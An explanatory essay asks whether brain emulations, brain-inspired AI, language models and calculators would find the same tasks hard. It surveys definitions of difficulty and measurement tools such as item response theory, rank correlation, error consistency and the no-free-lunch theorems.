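# Would brain-like and non-brain-like AI find the same things hard?

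## The question and the terms it needs

Some artificial intelligence (AI) designs copy the structure of the human brain, some borrow a few of its principles, and many have no connection with it. Whether the same things would be hard for all of these designs is an open question in AI research and cognitive science. Answering it means comparing their difficulty orderings, which are rankings of tasks or capabilities from easiest to hardest for a given system, under a stated measure of difficulty.

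Take two tasks: recognising a cat, and multiplying 4,827 by 9,316 without pen or paper. Nearly any adult recognises the cat in a fraction of a second, even from behind or half hidden under a sofa. The multiplication takes the same adult minutes and may well come out wrong. A pocket calculator multiplies at once and correctly, and engineers knew how to build multiplying machines decades before anyone could write a program that reliably picked cats out of photographs. (The usual name for this reversal is Moravec's paradox.)

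How hard a task is for a computer depends mostly on the design of the program, and very little on the chips that run it. The same chips can run a calculator program, a language model (a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing writing) or, in principle, a detailed copy of somebody's brain. These three would have trouble with different things, so it is too loose to say that multiplication is easy for computers and recognizing cats is hard.

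Even for one AI design, what is hard matches what people find hard on some tasks and differs on others. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on small chores of the sort that behavioural economists use to make people exert effort. The models averaged 100% on addition and 27.2% on counting zeros, although the economics literature has traditionally treated addition as the more demanding of the two. They did worst, at 25.0%, on Sudoku, which few people would call easy either.

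A shared order of difficulty would be very useful to forecasters. If every AI design found the same tasks hard, a system that had mastered one task could probably handle all the easier ones, and human experience would show which tasks come next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did not expect this. Milan's *General artificial intelligences will be aliens* quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) predicting "very different profiles of cognitive strengths and weaknesses" for AIs, at least early in their development. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, finds a similar expectation in a later chapter. Scientists have a separate reason to be interested. If every kind of system finds a task hard, the cause is probably something in the task, but we may learn something about brains from a task that only they find hard.

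### The range of designs

The design closest to the brain is whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading". In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They divide the work into three steps.

In the first step, scanning, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly thought this would require a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In the second step, translation, software lines up the images, traces each neuron, finds its synapses, works out its cell type and estimates how it responds to its inputs.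 This yields a database of parts, with rules for how they change from moment to moment. In the last step, simulation, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

Emulating a brain requires little understanding of why it works. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares emulation to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar assumption, but add that in practice builders would need some functional understanding, at least to tell which data matter.

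"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation", and the difference bears on difficulty. Suppose a system takes input I, has a state x that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces output O(t) = g(x(t)). On Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, a second system *simulates* the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It *emulates* the first only if it also produces those outputs in the same way, meaning that its state changes by the same rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

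*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same should apply to difficulty: a simulation might match a person's successes and failures on familiar tasks but differ on new ones, while an emulation should struggle wherever the person does, and for the same reasons.

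Nobody has an emulation of a human brain to test this on. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons among the roughly 16,000 in it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. For now, we can only deduce what an emulation would find hard from the definition of one, or infer it from much cruder systems.

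A brain-inspired system uses only some of the brain's principles. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom lists a few that are already available: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement (from reward), and it handles perception in a hierarchy. Programmers could adapt such principles without getting "all the messy biological details right".

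*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the second chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises his argument that an AI of this kind, which copies only a few key insights about brains, might be very unlike a human. This seems right, because a few principles leave so much of the design open. For example, people find mental multiplication hard partly because they have to hold several partial results in mind while working out the next one. An engineer could remove this obstacle by attaching an ordinary digital memory to a network with brain-like vision and brain-like reward learning.

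Designs with no link to brains or human data are at the far end. They include pocket calculators, theorem provers that search for proofs by fixed logical rules, and chess engines that learn only from games against themselves. Bostrom's "top-down" route to AI, which works from mathematical first principles and uses little or no biology, would also belong here.

Language models are hard to place in this range because it has two dimensions, structure and training data. Their structure is very different from the brain's. Artificial neural networks share some vocabulary with neuroscience, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a digest of the brain emulation report, calls modern AI architectures "fundamentally different" from brains. In their training data, though, language models are about as human as a system can be, since they learn from what people wrote. They are human-trained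 systems, meaning systems whose structure is not the brain's but whose training material (text, images or recorded behaviour) came from people.

This makes language models difficult to use as evidence. If a language model and a group of people rank a set of problems in the same order of difficulty, the reason may be that any system would rank them that way, or that the model absorbed the ranking from human writing. The second explanation would not apply to a chess engine that had never seen a human game. Human writing is also an uneven record of human thought. A printed multiplication table shows the answers but not the work of calculating them, and people seldom write down how they recognise a cat, because they don't notice any effort in doing it. A language model could therefore acquire much of human knowledge but only some of the human pattern of difficulty.

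### Four meanings of difficulty

"Hard" can mean at least four things, and much of the apparent disagreement on this subject comes from sliding between them.

| Meaning | What it counts | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build difficulty | Research effort and time before any system of a given design has the capability | No direct counterpart; evolution comes nearest | Years of work by researchers |
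| Learning difficulty | Data and computation a system needs to acquire the capability | Years of schooling or practice | Training examples and training computation |
| Running cost | Time, computation or text a trained system spends on a problem | Response time | Processor time, or the length of written reasoning |
| Failure rate | How often the system gets a problem wrong | Share of wrong answers | Share of wrong answers |

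Even within a single mind, a task can be high on one of the four measures and low on another. Learning to read takes a child years, but an adult reads a common word in a fraction of a second and almost never gets it wrong. Reading therefore has a high learning difficulty, a low running cost and a low failure rate, so it makes no sense to ask whether reading is "hard" without saying which measure is meant.

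These kinds of difficulty also differ in machines. Cat recognition had a high build difficulty, because researchers spent decades on approaches to vision that worked poorly. It also has a considerable learning difficulty, since an image-recognition network typically needs many labelled photographs. But a trained network labels a new photograph almost instantly and is usually right. Two people who disagree about whether cat recognition is hard for machines may therefore both be correct, if one is describing its history and the other the finished product.

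Multiplication has no learning difficulty for a calculator because the designer built in the procedure. A language model without a calculator program must get the ability from training, so learning difficulty, the computation needed to multiply, and failure rate all become relevant. Which tasks are harder than others therefore depends on what counts as "the system" and which tools it may use. The order also differs between a person with a calculator and a person without one.

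Running cost and failure rate are the easiest of the four to compare between people and machines, because an experimenter can give both the same problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared running cost by having people and AI models judge the same kinds of content-moderation dilemma, and recording how long the people took and how much reasoning the models wrote before answering. The models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps. Researchers usually measure this text in reasoning tokens, each of which is a word or piece of a word. Seconds and tokens have no common scale, but researchers can rank the kinds of dilemma by each measure and compare the two rankings.

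Build difficulty is much harder to measure. It depends on which problems researchers cared about, how much money they had and how fast their computers were. It is also a property of a whole line of designs, and each capability is achieved for the first time only once, so the measurement can't be repeated.

### What an emulation would inherit

By definition, a faithful emulation of a human brain would match humans in which tasks take more resources to perform and which tasks it fails more often. No experiment is needed to establish this, because a model that got these orderings badly wrong would not count as faithful.

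Speed makes no difference to the argument. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run faster or slower than the original. If a person needs 0.3 seconds for the cat and 180 seconds for the multiplication, an emulation at a tenth of human speed would need 3 seconds and 1,800 seconds, and the ranking would stay the same. It would also stay the same if one counted computation instead of time, provided that the program updates every synapse at every step, because each second of emulated thought then takes the same amount of computation. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, predicts that engineers will save computation by skipping idle synapses. In that case a second of intense brain activity would take more computation than a quiet one, and two tasks that need nearly equal amounts might swap places, but the cat and the multiplication would not.

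Randomness doesn't undermine the result either. Brains are noisy, so an emulation might get a sum wrong that the original happened to get right. But a failure rate is an average over many attempts, and Sandberg and Bostrom require the emulation's behaviour to stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

The memo starts from an estimate that running a human brain model in real time would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second, before engineering savings that might cut the figure by a factor of ten or more. The emulated person would still need minutes to multiply 4,827 by 9,316, because they would have no more access to the processors' arithmetic than people have to the chemistry of their own neurons.

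The kind of emulation determines which human's ordering of tasks by difficulty it inherits. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity, from an "individual" one, which reproduces the activity of one particular brain and keeps most of its memories and skills. The generic version should have something like an average human ordering. An individual emulation of someone exceptionally fast at mental arithmetic would find multiplication far easier than most people do.

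Learning difficulty is less straightforward. An emulation of an adult starts with everything the adult had already learned, so it does not need to learn those skills. For new skills, the order of difficulty should match the human one only if the model also reproduces how synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear. Most demonstrations so far leave this out. The memo points out that an emulation with its synapses frozen might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. It could perhaps recognise cats for as long as it ran, but it could not learn to recognise a new friend.

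Build difficulty is different again, because an emulation's capabilities would arrive more or less together. An ordinary AI project can solve chess and leave vision for later. An emulation project copies the machinery for vision, arithmetic and chess in the same scan, and has none of these abilities until the copy works. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "very sharp threshold" in how well an emulation runs as the technology behind it improves, and Hanson agrees. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains the jump by saying that emulators would be "stealing" a technology rather than designing it.

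If that is right, the build difficulty of an emulation is nearly the same for every capability. Cat recognition and multiplication would both take the research effort needed to get the emulation working. The emulation would therefore closely match people in how much computation each task takes and how often it fails, but its capabilities would have hardly any order of build difficulty to compare with that of other designs.

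The word "nearly" matters in that claim because the claim depends on the porting picture, in which builders copy the brain without understanding it, and not everyone accepts that picture. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out his doubts in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). If builders have to work out what each part of the brain is for, they will presumably work out some parts before others, so the capabilities could come in some order after all.

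Researchers would also produce partial emulations on the way to a full one. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones include emulating a single neural system, such as the retina or a circuit in the primary visual cortex. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can reach whole brain emulation without producing such partial emulations, and that AI developers would use them. AI might then gain visual capabilities well before arithmetic. Bostrom similarly expected emulation research to contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

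Fast brain processes are better understood than slow ones, which is another reason to expect at least one step in the curve. According to the memo, the equations for how neurons pass signals over milliseconds and seconds are well established, while the rules for how the brain changes over hours and days are the critical uncertainty. An emulation might therefore recognise cats and do short sums some years before it could learn a language. The flat ordering seems most likely to hold for tasks a brain can do within a few minutes using what it already knows.

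An emulation that isn't fully faithful is not guaranteed to have a human ordering, and it may not have a flat build ordering either. Bostrom thought the technology would probably pass through such a stage and produce what he called a "distorted human-ish mind". *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes low-fidelity copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects. Hanson was more pessimistic, and expected that most brain models that were not quite good enough would go mad because they lacked details such as hormonal regulation.

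How far the ordering would shift depends on which parts of the emulation are wrong. The memo argues that moment-to-moment thinking is fairly robust, since patients who have lost a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning looks more fragile, because drugs, sleep loss and small genetic differences all affect it. On this view, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, still recognisable but with altered learning, emotional control and personality. It might keep the human ordering for recognising cats and doing arithmetic but lose it for learning new skills. A fault in short-term memory would instead make multiplication much harder without affecting cat recognition. The definition of an emulation doesn't determine which of these faults a real project would run into.

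## How two difficulty orderings are compared

To check whether a person and an AI system find the same things hard, a researcher rates how difficult each item is for the person and for the AI, then measures how well the two rankings agree. There are several ways to do each step, and they can give different answers from the same data.

### Difficulty read off test-takers

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is its failure rate. This depends on who took the test, since a sum that most ten-year-olds fail may give adults no trouble. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, tries to remove this dependence by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every item together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

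P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance.

*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which reports on a new test for students, explains that the ideal behind this model is for a comparison between two items not to depend on which students answered them. The ideal applies only within some "frame of reference", such as students on similar courses. If it also held across people, language models and chess engines, they would all share one difficulty ordering.

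In the Rasch model, if one item is harder than another at one level of ability, it is harder at every level, because the model's curves all have the same shape and never cross. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (Madison, Wind and colleagues, 2023) calls this property invariant item ordering.

Real items often break this rule, because some separate weak from strong test-takers more sharply than others. The two-parameter model adds a number a, called discrimination, for how steeply success rises with ability:

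P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose item A is a riddle that able people solve only somewhat more often than others, and item B is a calculation that almost everyone gets right once they know the method.

| Item | a | b | Success at θ = 0 | Success at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (riddle) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| B (calculation) | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The calculation is much harder than the riddle for the weaker test-taker and easier for the stronger one. The curves cross at θ = 1.33, where the success rate on both items is 66%. The ordering flips even though ability has only one dimension in this example. So the general factor that researchers have found in AI benchmark scores cannot by itself show that all systems share a difficulty ordering.

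If the weaker test-taker in this example were a person and the stronger one an AI system, the flip would not be evidence of a difference between brains and computers, because a more able person would show the same flip. Before drawing conclusions about design, a researcher should compare systems of similar ability, or at least check whether strong and weak people already disagree about which items are harder.

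Which of two problems is harder sometimes depends on the ability of the person solving them. Madison and colleagues analysed a short mathematics test taken by 873 middle-school students. In the more flexible of their two statistical models, one problem was harder than another for students who had not mastered the skill, and easier for students who had. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021), in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, write that a whole set of items rarely keeps one ordering at every level, and that ranking items by their difficulty parameter, b, is wrong when their response curves cross. Some tests come close to a single ordering. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series* examined part of a well-known reasoning test, the Standard Progressive Matrices, and found only three significant violations of a single ordering,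 all involving the first item. "The human ordering" is therefore an average over a particular sample of people, and on some tests it hides real differences between them.

An item's wording can also change its place in the ordering. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 fairly small language models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated the difficulties separately for each language. The rank correlation between two languages averaged only about 0.5, with 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. Some problems kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved through most of the ordering.

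The models and the arithmetic were the same throughout, so a correlation of 0.5 between people and a model is weak evidence that they solve problems differently. All the models in this study had fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and larger models may be less sensitive to language.

Item response theory can compare any existing designs that can take the same test, as long as the researcher estimates difficulties separately for each group. Pooling people and models would produce a compromise ordering that might describe neither. The method can't be used for a design with no test-takers, which rules out emulations for now.

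### Difficulty derived from the task

In *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) proposes a measure of difficulty that needs no test-takers. Under this measure, a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy. A policy is any procedure for doing the task, and it is acceptable if its average score reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

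An earlier note, Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, gives the formula. If a policy is a program L bits long that runs for S steps, the difficulty of the task is the smallest value of

L + log₂ S

among all acceptable policies. The formula comes from imagining a blind search that tries every possible program, starting with the shortest. Such a search goes through roughly 2^L programs before it reaches one of length L. If it runs each for S steps, it takes about 2^L × S steps altogether, and the logarithm of that is L + log₂ S.

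Suppose two programs can solve a maze, and each doubling of the steps counts as much as one extra bit of program. One program is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 25 bits long but takes only 16 steps, for a total of 25 + 4 = 29. The maze has a difficulty of 29, because the longer program is easier to find once running time is included.

A fuller version of the formula adds the logarithm of the number of trials needed to confirm that a policy is good enough, so a task gets a higher difficulty when its best policy only just passes. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, a 10-bit policy that takes 200 steps and clears the threshold easily needs 4 trials, for a difficulty of 19.6. A policy of the same length and speed that barely clears it needs 93 trials, which raises the difficulty to 24.2.

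The threshold also makes a large difference. Hernández-Orallo discusses a task that psychologists have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, in which they choose whichever of two panels has fewer dots. A program could count the dots. It could also estimate which panel is less dark by checking random points on each and choosing the one where fewer points land on a dot. With 50 points per panel, this crude method is right about 85% of the time, which would pass the 80% threshold that many animal studies use. With 10 points, it is right about 75% of the time and would fail. Under a stricter threshold, the search would have to find a method closer to counting.

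The same example shows why it is hard to assign a difficulty to a single item. All pairs of panels are about equally easy for a program that counts, but pairs with nearly equal areas of black are hard for one that samples points. Two systems could get the same overall score on this task and have quite different difficulty orderings within it. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines an item's difficulty only relative to its task. Taken alone, 1252/626 would be no harder than 6/3, because a program could just memorise the answer 2.

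This measure can rank tasks for designs that nobody has built, which item response theory cannot do. But it gives every design the same ranking, so it can't show whether two designs find different tasks hard. It is more useful as a neutral standard to compare each design with.

The standard is not perfectly neutral, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that difficulty depends on the choice of "reference machine". A machine with built-in circuits for recognising edges and shapes would need a much shorter program to recognise cats than an ordinary computer. If the reference machine were a brain, the measure might well give an ordering closer to the human one, but nobody knows how to write the programs needed to calculate it.

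Nobody knows the shortest acceptable program for most interesting tasks, even on an ordinary computer, but rough comparisons are still possible. Long multiplication fits into a few lines of code, and no known program for recognising cats is nearly as short, so multiplication would almost certainly rank as easier. This matches the ordering for a calculator and reverses the ordering for humans. Program length mostly reflects how hard it is to find a method, so it is closest to learning difficulty, whereas a person multiplying 4,827 by 9,316 already knows the method and struggles to carry it out.

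### Rank correlation

Once each system has an ordering, the usual way to compare them is Spearman's rank correlation. For n items with no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose people and a model each rank three mazes and three sums from easiest (1) to hardest (6):

| Item | Rank for people | Rank for the model | d² |
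|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Medium maze | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Large maze | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Short sum | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Medium sum | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Long sum | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 54, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 54)/(6 × 35) = −0.54. But the correlation is +1 for the mazes alone and +1 for the sums alone. The order of difficulty within each type of task is the same for people and the model, and differs only in whether mazes are harder than sums. Something similar happened in an experiment where people and reasoning models solved puzzles.

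The correlation over all items can also be positive when the model reverses people's ordering within each task family. If the model found all the mazes easier than all the sums, as people do, but ranked the mazes 3, 2, 1 and the sums 6, 5, 4, the correlation would be −1 within each family and +0.54 over all six items.

A single correlation over items from several task families can mislead in either direction, because it combines agreement within families with agreement between them. Agreement within a family is less surprising. A larger maze contains more of whatever makes mazes hard, so almost any solver should find it harder. There is no similar reason to expect a large maze to be harder or easier than a long sum, so differences in design can affect that ordering more. Researchers should report both kinds of agreement and include enough task families to measure the second, since a study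 with two families contains only one comparison between families, however many items it uses.

Very small samples can also produce perfect agreement by luck. Two random rankings of three items are identical one time in six.

### Error consistency

Rank correlation needs a graded difficulty for each item, and therefore many test-takers or repeated attempts. Error consistency needs only one right or wrong answer per item from each system. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare how people and neural networks recognise objects. It starts from c_obs, the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Some of this overlap would occur by chance. If the two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is

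c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The chance overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they fail on 8 of the same pictures, each also fails on 12 that the other gets right. They therefore agree on 76 pictures, and κ = (0.76 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.25. If they failed on the same 20 pictures, κ would be 1, and if they shared no failures, it would be −0.25.

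When the network and the person are equally accurate, a κ of 0.25 is what would result if the network copied the person's result, right or wrong, on a quarter of the pictures and did the rest independently. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

Error consistency (κ) is closely related to difficulty orderings. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compares a model's successes with the share of people who get each item right, and shows that κ is then a rescaled covariance between the two. It is positive when the model tends to succeed on items that more people get right.

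Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. If the person in the example still gets 80 pictures right and the network gets 95, κ can be at most 0.35, even if the person also gets wrong all five pictures that the network does. κ is always 0 if only one of them makes errors, and undefined if neither does. A low score may therefore mean only that the model is better than people at the task. Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results regardless of the model's accuracy.

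They also warn that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in earlier work. Small differences between two models' scores therefore usually mean very little.

### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly on which items are hard, so a model shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with them. To find a realistic maximum, a researcher can randomly split the human sample in half, rank the items by difficulty for each half, and correlate the two rankings. The average correlation over many random splits is a split-half ceiling.

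If the halves correlate at 0.80, a model that correlates with people at 0.75 has come close to the ceiling. If they correlate at 0.98, the same 0.75 leaves a real disagreement to explain. Half a sample gives noisier rankings than the whole, so researchers often adjust a split-half correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.80 into 0.89. (The formula was derived for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for ranks.)

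A split-half ceiling can be high even when individuals differ widely, because averaging over thousands of people gives the two halves nearly the same ordering. For error consistency, researchers often use the average score between pairs of people as the ceiling, which does reflect individual differences. Athreya and Malladi found an average of 0.489 for ten people identifying objects from silhouettes, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Comparing each person with the average of the other nine gave almost the same result, 0.487.

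The ceiling also depends on which pictures are used. Geirhos and colleagues found an average agreement of 0.331 between people on pictures of objects with the surface texture of a different object. A model that scored 0.33 would match the typical pair of people on those pictures but score well below the typical pair on the silhouettes.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

None of these methods works well when a system gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Suppose people fail one item 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, while a model fails them 0.1% and 0.3% of the time. Both fail the second item three times as often as the first. A hundred attempts at each item would probably show that people find the second harder, but the model would have a 67% chance of making no mistakes at all, in which case the two items would look equally easy for it.

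Item response theory has a formula for this loss. Dhar and colleagues give the information that one answer provides about ability in the two-parameter model as a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer and a is the question's discrimination. For a given a, this is about 25 times smaller at a success rate of 99% than at 50%, and it is zero at 0% and 100%. Difficulty estimates lose precision in the same way. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes this problem when exam writers try out new questions on language models in place of students. If nearly all the simulated students get the easy questions right, the difficulty estimates for those questions become unreliable.

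This is common with current AI. The language models that averaged 100% on addition in *Artificial Effort* must have found some sums harder than others, but their failure rates could not show which. Harder items would help, but people might score near 0% on them, which would hide the human ordering instead.

Researchers can also compare how much time or text a system spends on each item, because a model that always gets the answer right may still write more for some items than for others. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, adapt a statistical model of human response times to do this. It treats the logarithm of the time or text as a sum of several parts, including how much effort the item tends to require, how much the system generally deliberates, and outside influences such as hardware and settings. The item's part can then be used to order items by difficulty. They caution that the seconds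 an AI system takes often depend on network delays and on how many other requests the computer is handling, so reasoning tokens are usually a better measure of its effort. Even tokens partly reflect choices by the developers, who can train or instruct a model to think for longer.

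## Why different designs might agree

Whether a brain or a calculator multiplies 4,827 by 9,316, the answer has to come out as 44,968,332, and neither can get there reliably without taking every digit into account. This is the intuition behind the case for a shared difficulty ordering. As an argument, it runs:

1. Every task has a structure that any solver must deal with.
2. That structure fixes much of what the task costs a solver.
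3. Different solvers should therefore rank tasks in much the same order.

A task's "structure" could mean the minimum number of steps it takes, the information it requires, or the smaller tasks it contains. Under each definition, the opening premise is true of some tasks, but the conclusion follows for far fewer.

### Minimum numbers of steps

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, researchers have proved that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain number of steps to solve some problems. For example, a list of n names to be sorted can start in n! orders, and comparing two names has only two possible outcomes. A method that sorts only by comparing pairs therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 22 for ten names and 525 for a hundred.

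We can't tell which task a solver will find harder just from the minimum work each requires, since a solver could be wasteful on the short list and efficient on the long one. The ranking is certain only if the most work any solver does on the short list is less than the least any solver could do on the long one. This is true of sorting by comparison, provided the solver never repeats a comparison. Comparing each of ten names with all the others takes only 45 comparisons, while sorting a hundred names takes at least 525 in the worst case. Any brain or machine that sorts this way will therefore find a hundred names harder than ten in the worst case.

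No such proof covers recognising cats and multiplying numbers. The school method for multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products and some additions, which is a tiny amount of work for a computer or for the billions of neurons in a brain. Nobody has a useful minimum for the work needed to recognise a cat. If both minimums are far below the work real systems do, which task is harder for a design depends on how much unnecessary work it does on each.

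Proofs of this type also apply only to a stated kind of method. A clerk who sorts names into 26 trays by first letter is not comparing pairs of names, so the minimum of log₂(n!) comparisons does not apply. And a minimum number of steps does not determine how often a solver makes mistakes.

### The information a task requires

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the information in a set of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. Suppose a learner has to learn the labels of 1,000 pictures, and each label is one of ten words picked at random. With no pattern to exploit, the learner must store about 1,000 × log₂10 ≈ 3,322 bits. If the ten words repeat in a cycle instead, one line of code can produce the whole list. Goldblum and colleagues prove more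 generally that no classifier can do appreciably better than guessing on random labels if its description is short compared with the list of labels.

This limit applies to both neurons and chips, and it mostly concerns learning difficulty. Any design should need more storage for a long random list than for a short one. But the limit is again only a minimum, and designs differ in which patterns they detect. A short program can generate the first thousand digits of pi, but a schoolchild memorising them will find them about as hard as random digits.

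How hard a task is also depends on what the system already knows. Goldblum and colleagues define conditional complexity, K(y|x), as the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. If x is everything a system has before it starts on the task, K(y|x) is roughly how much it still has to learn. A newborn's brain has a visual system shaped by evolution, and a new calculator has arithmetic circuits, so they have very different amounts left to learn for vision and arithmetic.

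### Composition

Many tasks contain smaller ones. If a system can succeed at task B only by succeeding at task A, it will fail at B at least as often as at A. For example, someone who gets each of two independent steps right 90% of the time will complete both only 81% of the time. This result is stronger than a minimum because it ranks the tasks directly, for any system that meets the condition.

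However, composition gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of tasks but not others. In the earlier example of three mazes and three sums, composition can rank the mazes by size and the sums by length, but it can't rank the mazes against the sums. Six items have 720 possible orderings, and 20 of them keep the mazes in order of size and the sums in order of length. The people and the model each followed one of these 20, yet their orderings had a rank correlation of −0.54.

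The condition also fails when a design can reach B without A. A person playing chess on a wooden board has to recognise the pieces, but a chess engine receives the position as data and can beat the world champion without being able to recognise a knight in a photograph. So the abilities a task requires often depend on the method. Some relations do hold for every method. For example, any system that can multiply every pair of numbers can also square, because squaring is a special case of multiplying. Multiplying and recognising cats are not related in this way.

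In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn simple tasks before combinations of them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and chained them into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned when a model first reached a fixed accuracy on it during training. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the composite task no earlier than its parts. In 19 it learned the composite task before one of the parts, and in 3 before both.

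All three of the complete reversals involved giving the first letter of a word. A model might learn a combination common in its training text as a single unit, without first mastering the parts, although Liu and colleagues do not show that this happened. The 54 cases that fit the prediction are also weaker evidence than they look. A model with 85% accuracy on two unrelated skills would get about 72% on their combination, so it would pass an 80% threshold on the parts first even if it had learned nothing about how they fit together.

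### The no-free-lunch theorems

A set of mathematical results known as the no-free-lunch theorems seems to threaten the whole argument. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider search problems in which an algorithm checks candidates one at a time, looking for a good one. There is a finite set of candidates, and a problem f gives each candidate a value from another finite set. After m different checks, the algorithm has seen a sequence of values d. Their theorem is that, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

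Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible problem f. Any score based on the values found therefore has the same average for all algorithms. If one algorithm beats another on some problems, it must lose by the same total amount on the rest.

An example with three boxes shows what this means for difficulty. Each box holds a prize (1) or nothing (0), which makes eight possible problems. One algorithm opens the boxes from left to right and the other from right to left, and each stops at the first prize.

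| Contents | Boxes opened, left to right | Boxes opened, right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | No prize | No prize |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

Each algorithm finds a prize in the first box it opens on four problems, in the second on two and in the third on one, and fails on one. The theorem guarantees that these counts match, but not that the same problems are easy for both algorithms. For example, the arrangement 001 is the hardest solvable problem for one algorithm and among the easiest for the other.

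For both algorithms, more prizes make the problem easier. Averaged over every possible order of opening the boxes, finding a prize takes 2 looks if there is one prize, 1.33 if there are two and 1 if there are three. More generally, Wolpert and Macready prove that, averaged over all algorithms, a problem's difficulty depends only on how many candidates have each value. In a very large search space where one candidate in a thousand is good enough, about 37% of all algorithms would still have found nothing good enough after 1,000 checks. If one in a hundred is good enough, only about 0.004% would. The scarcity of good answers is therefore a difficulty that belongs to the problem itself, though any particular algorithm can do much better or worse than average.

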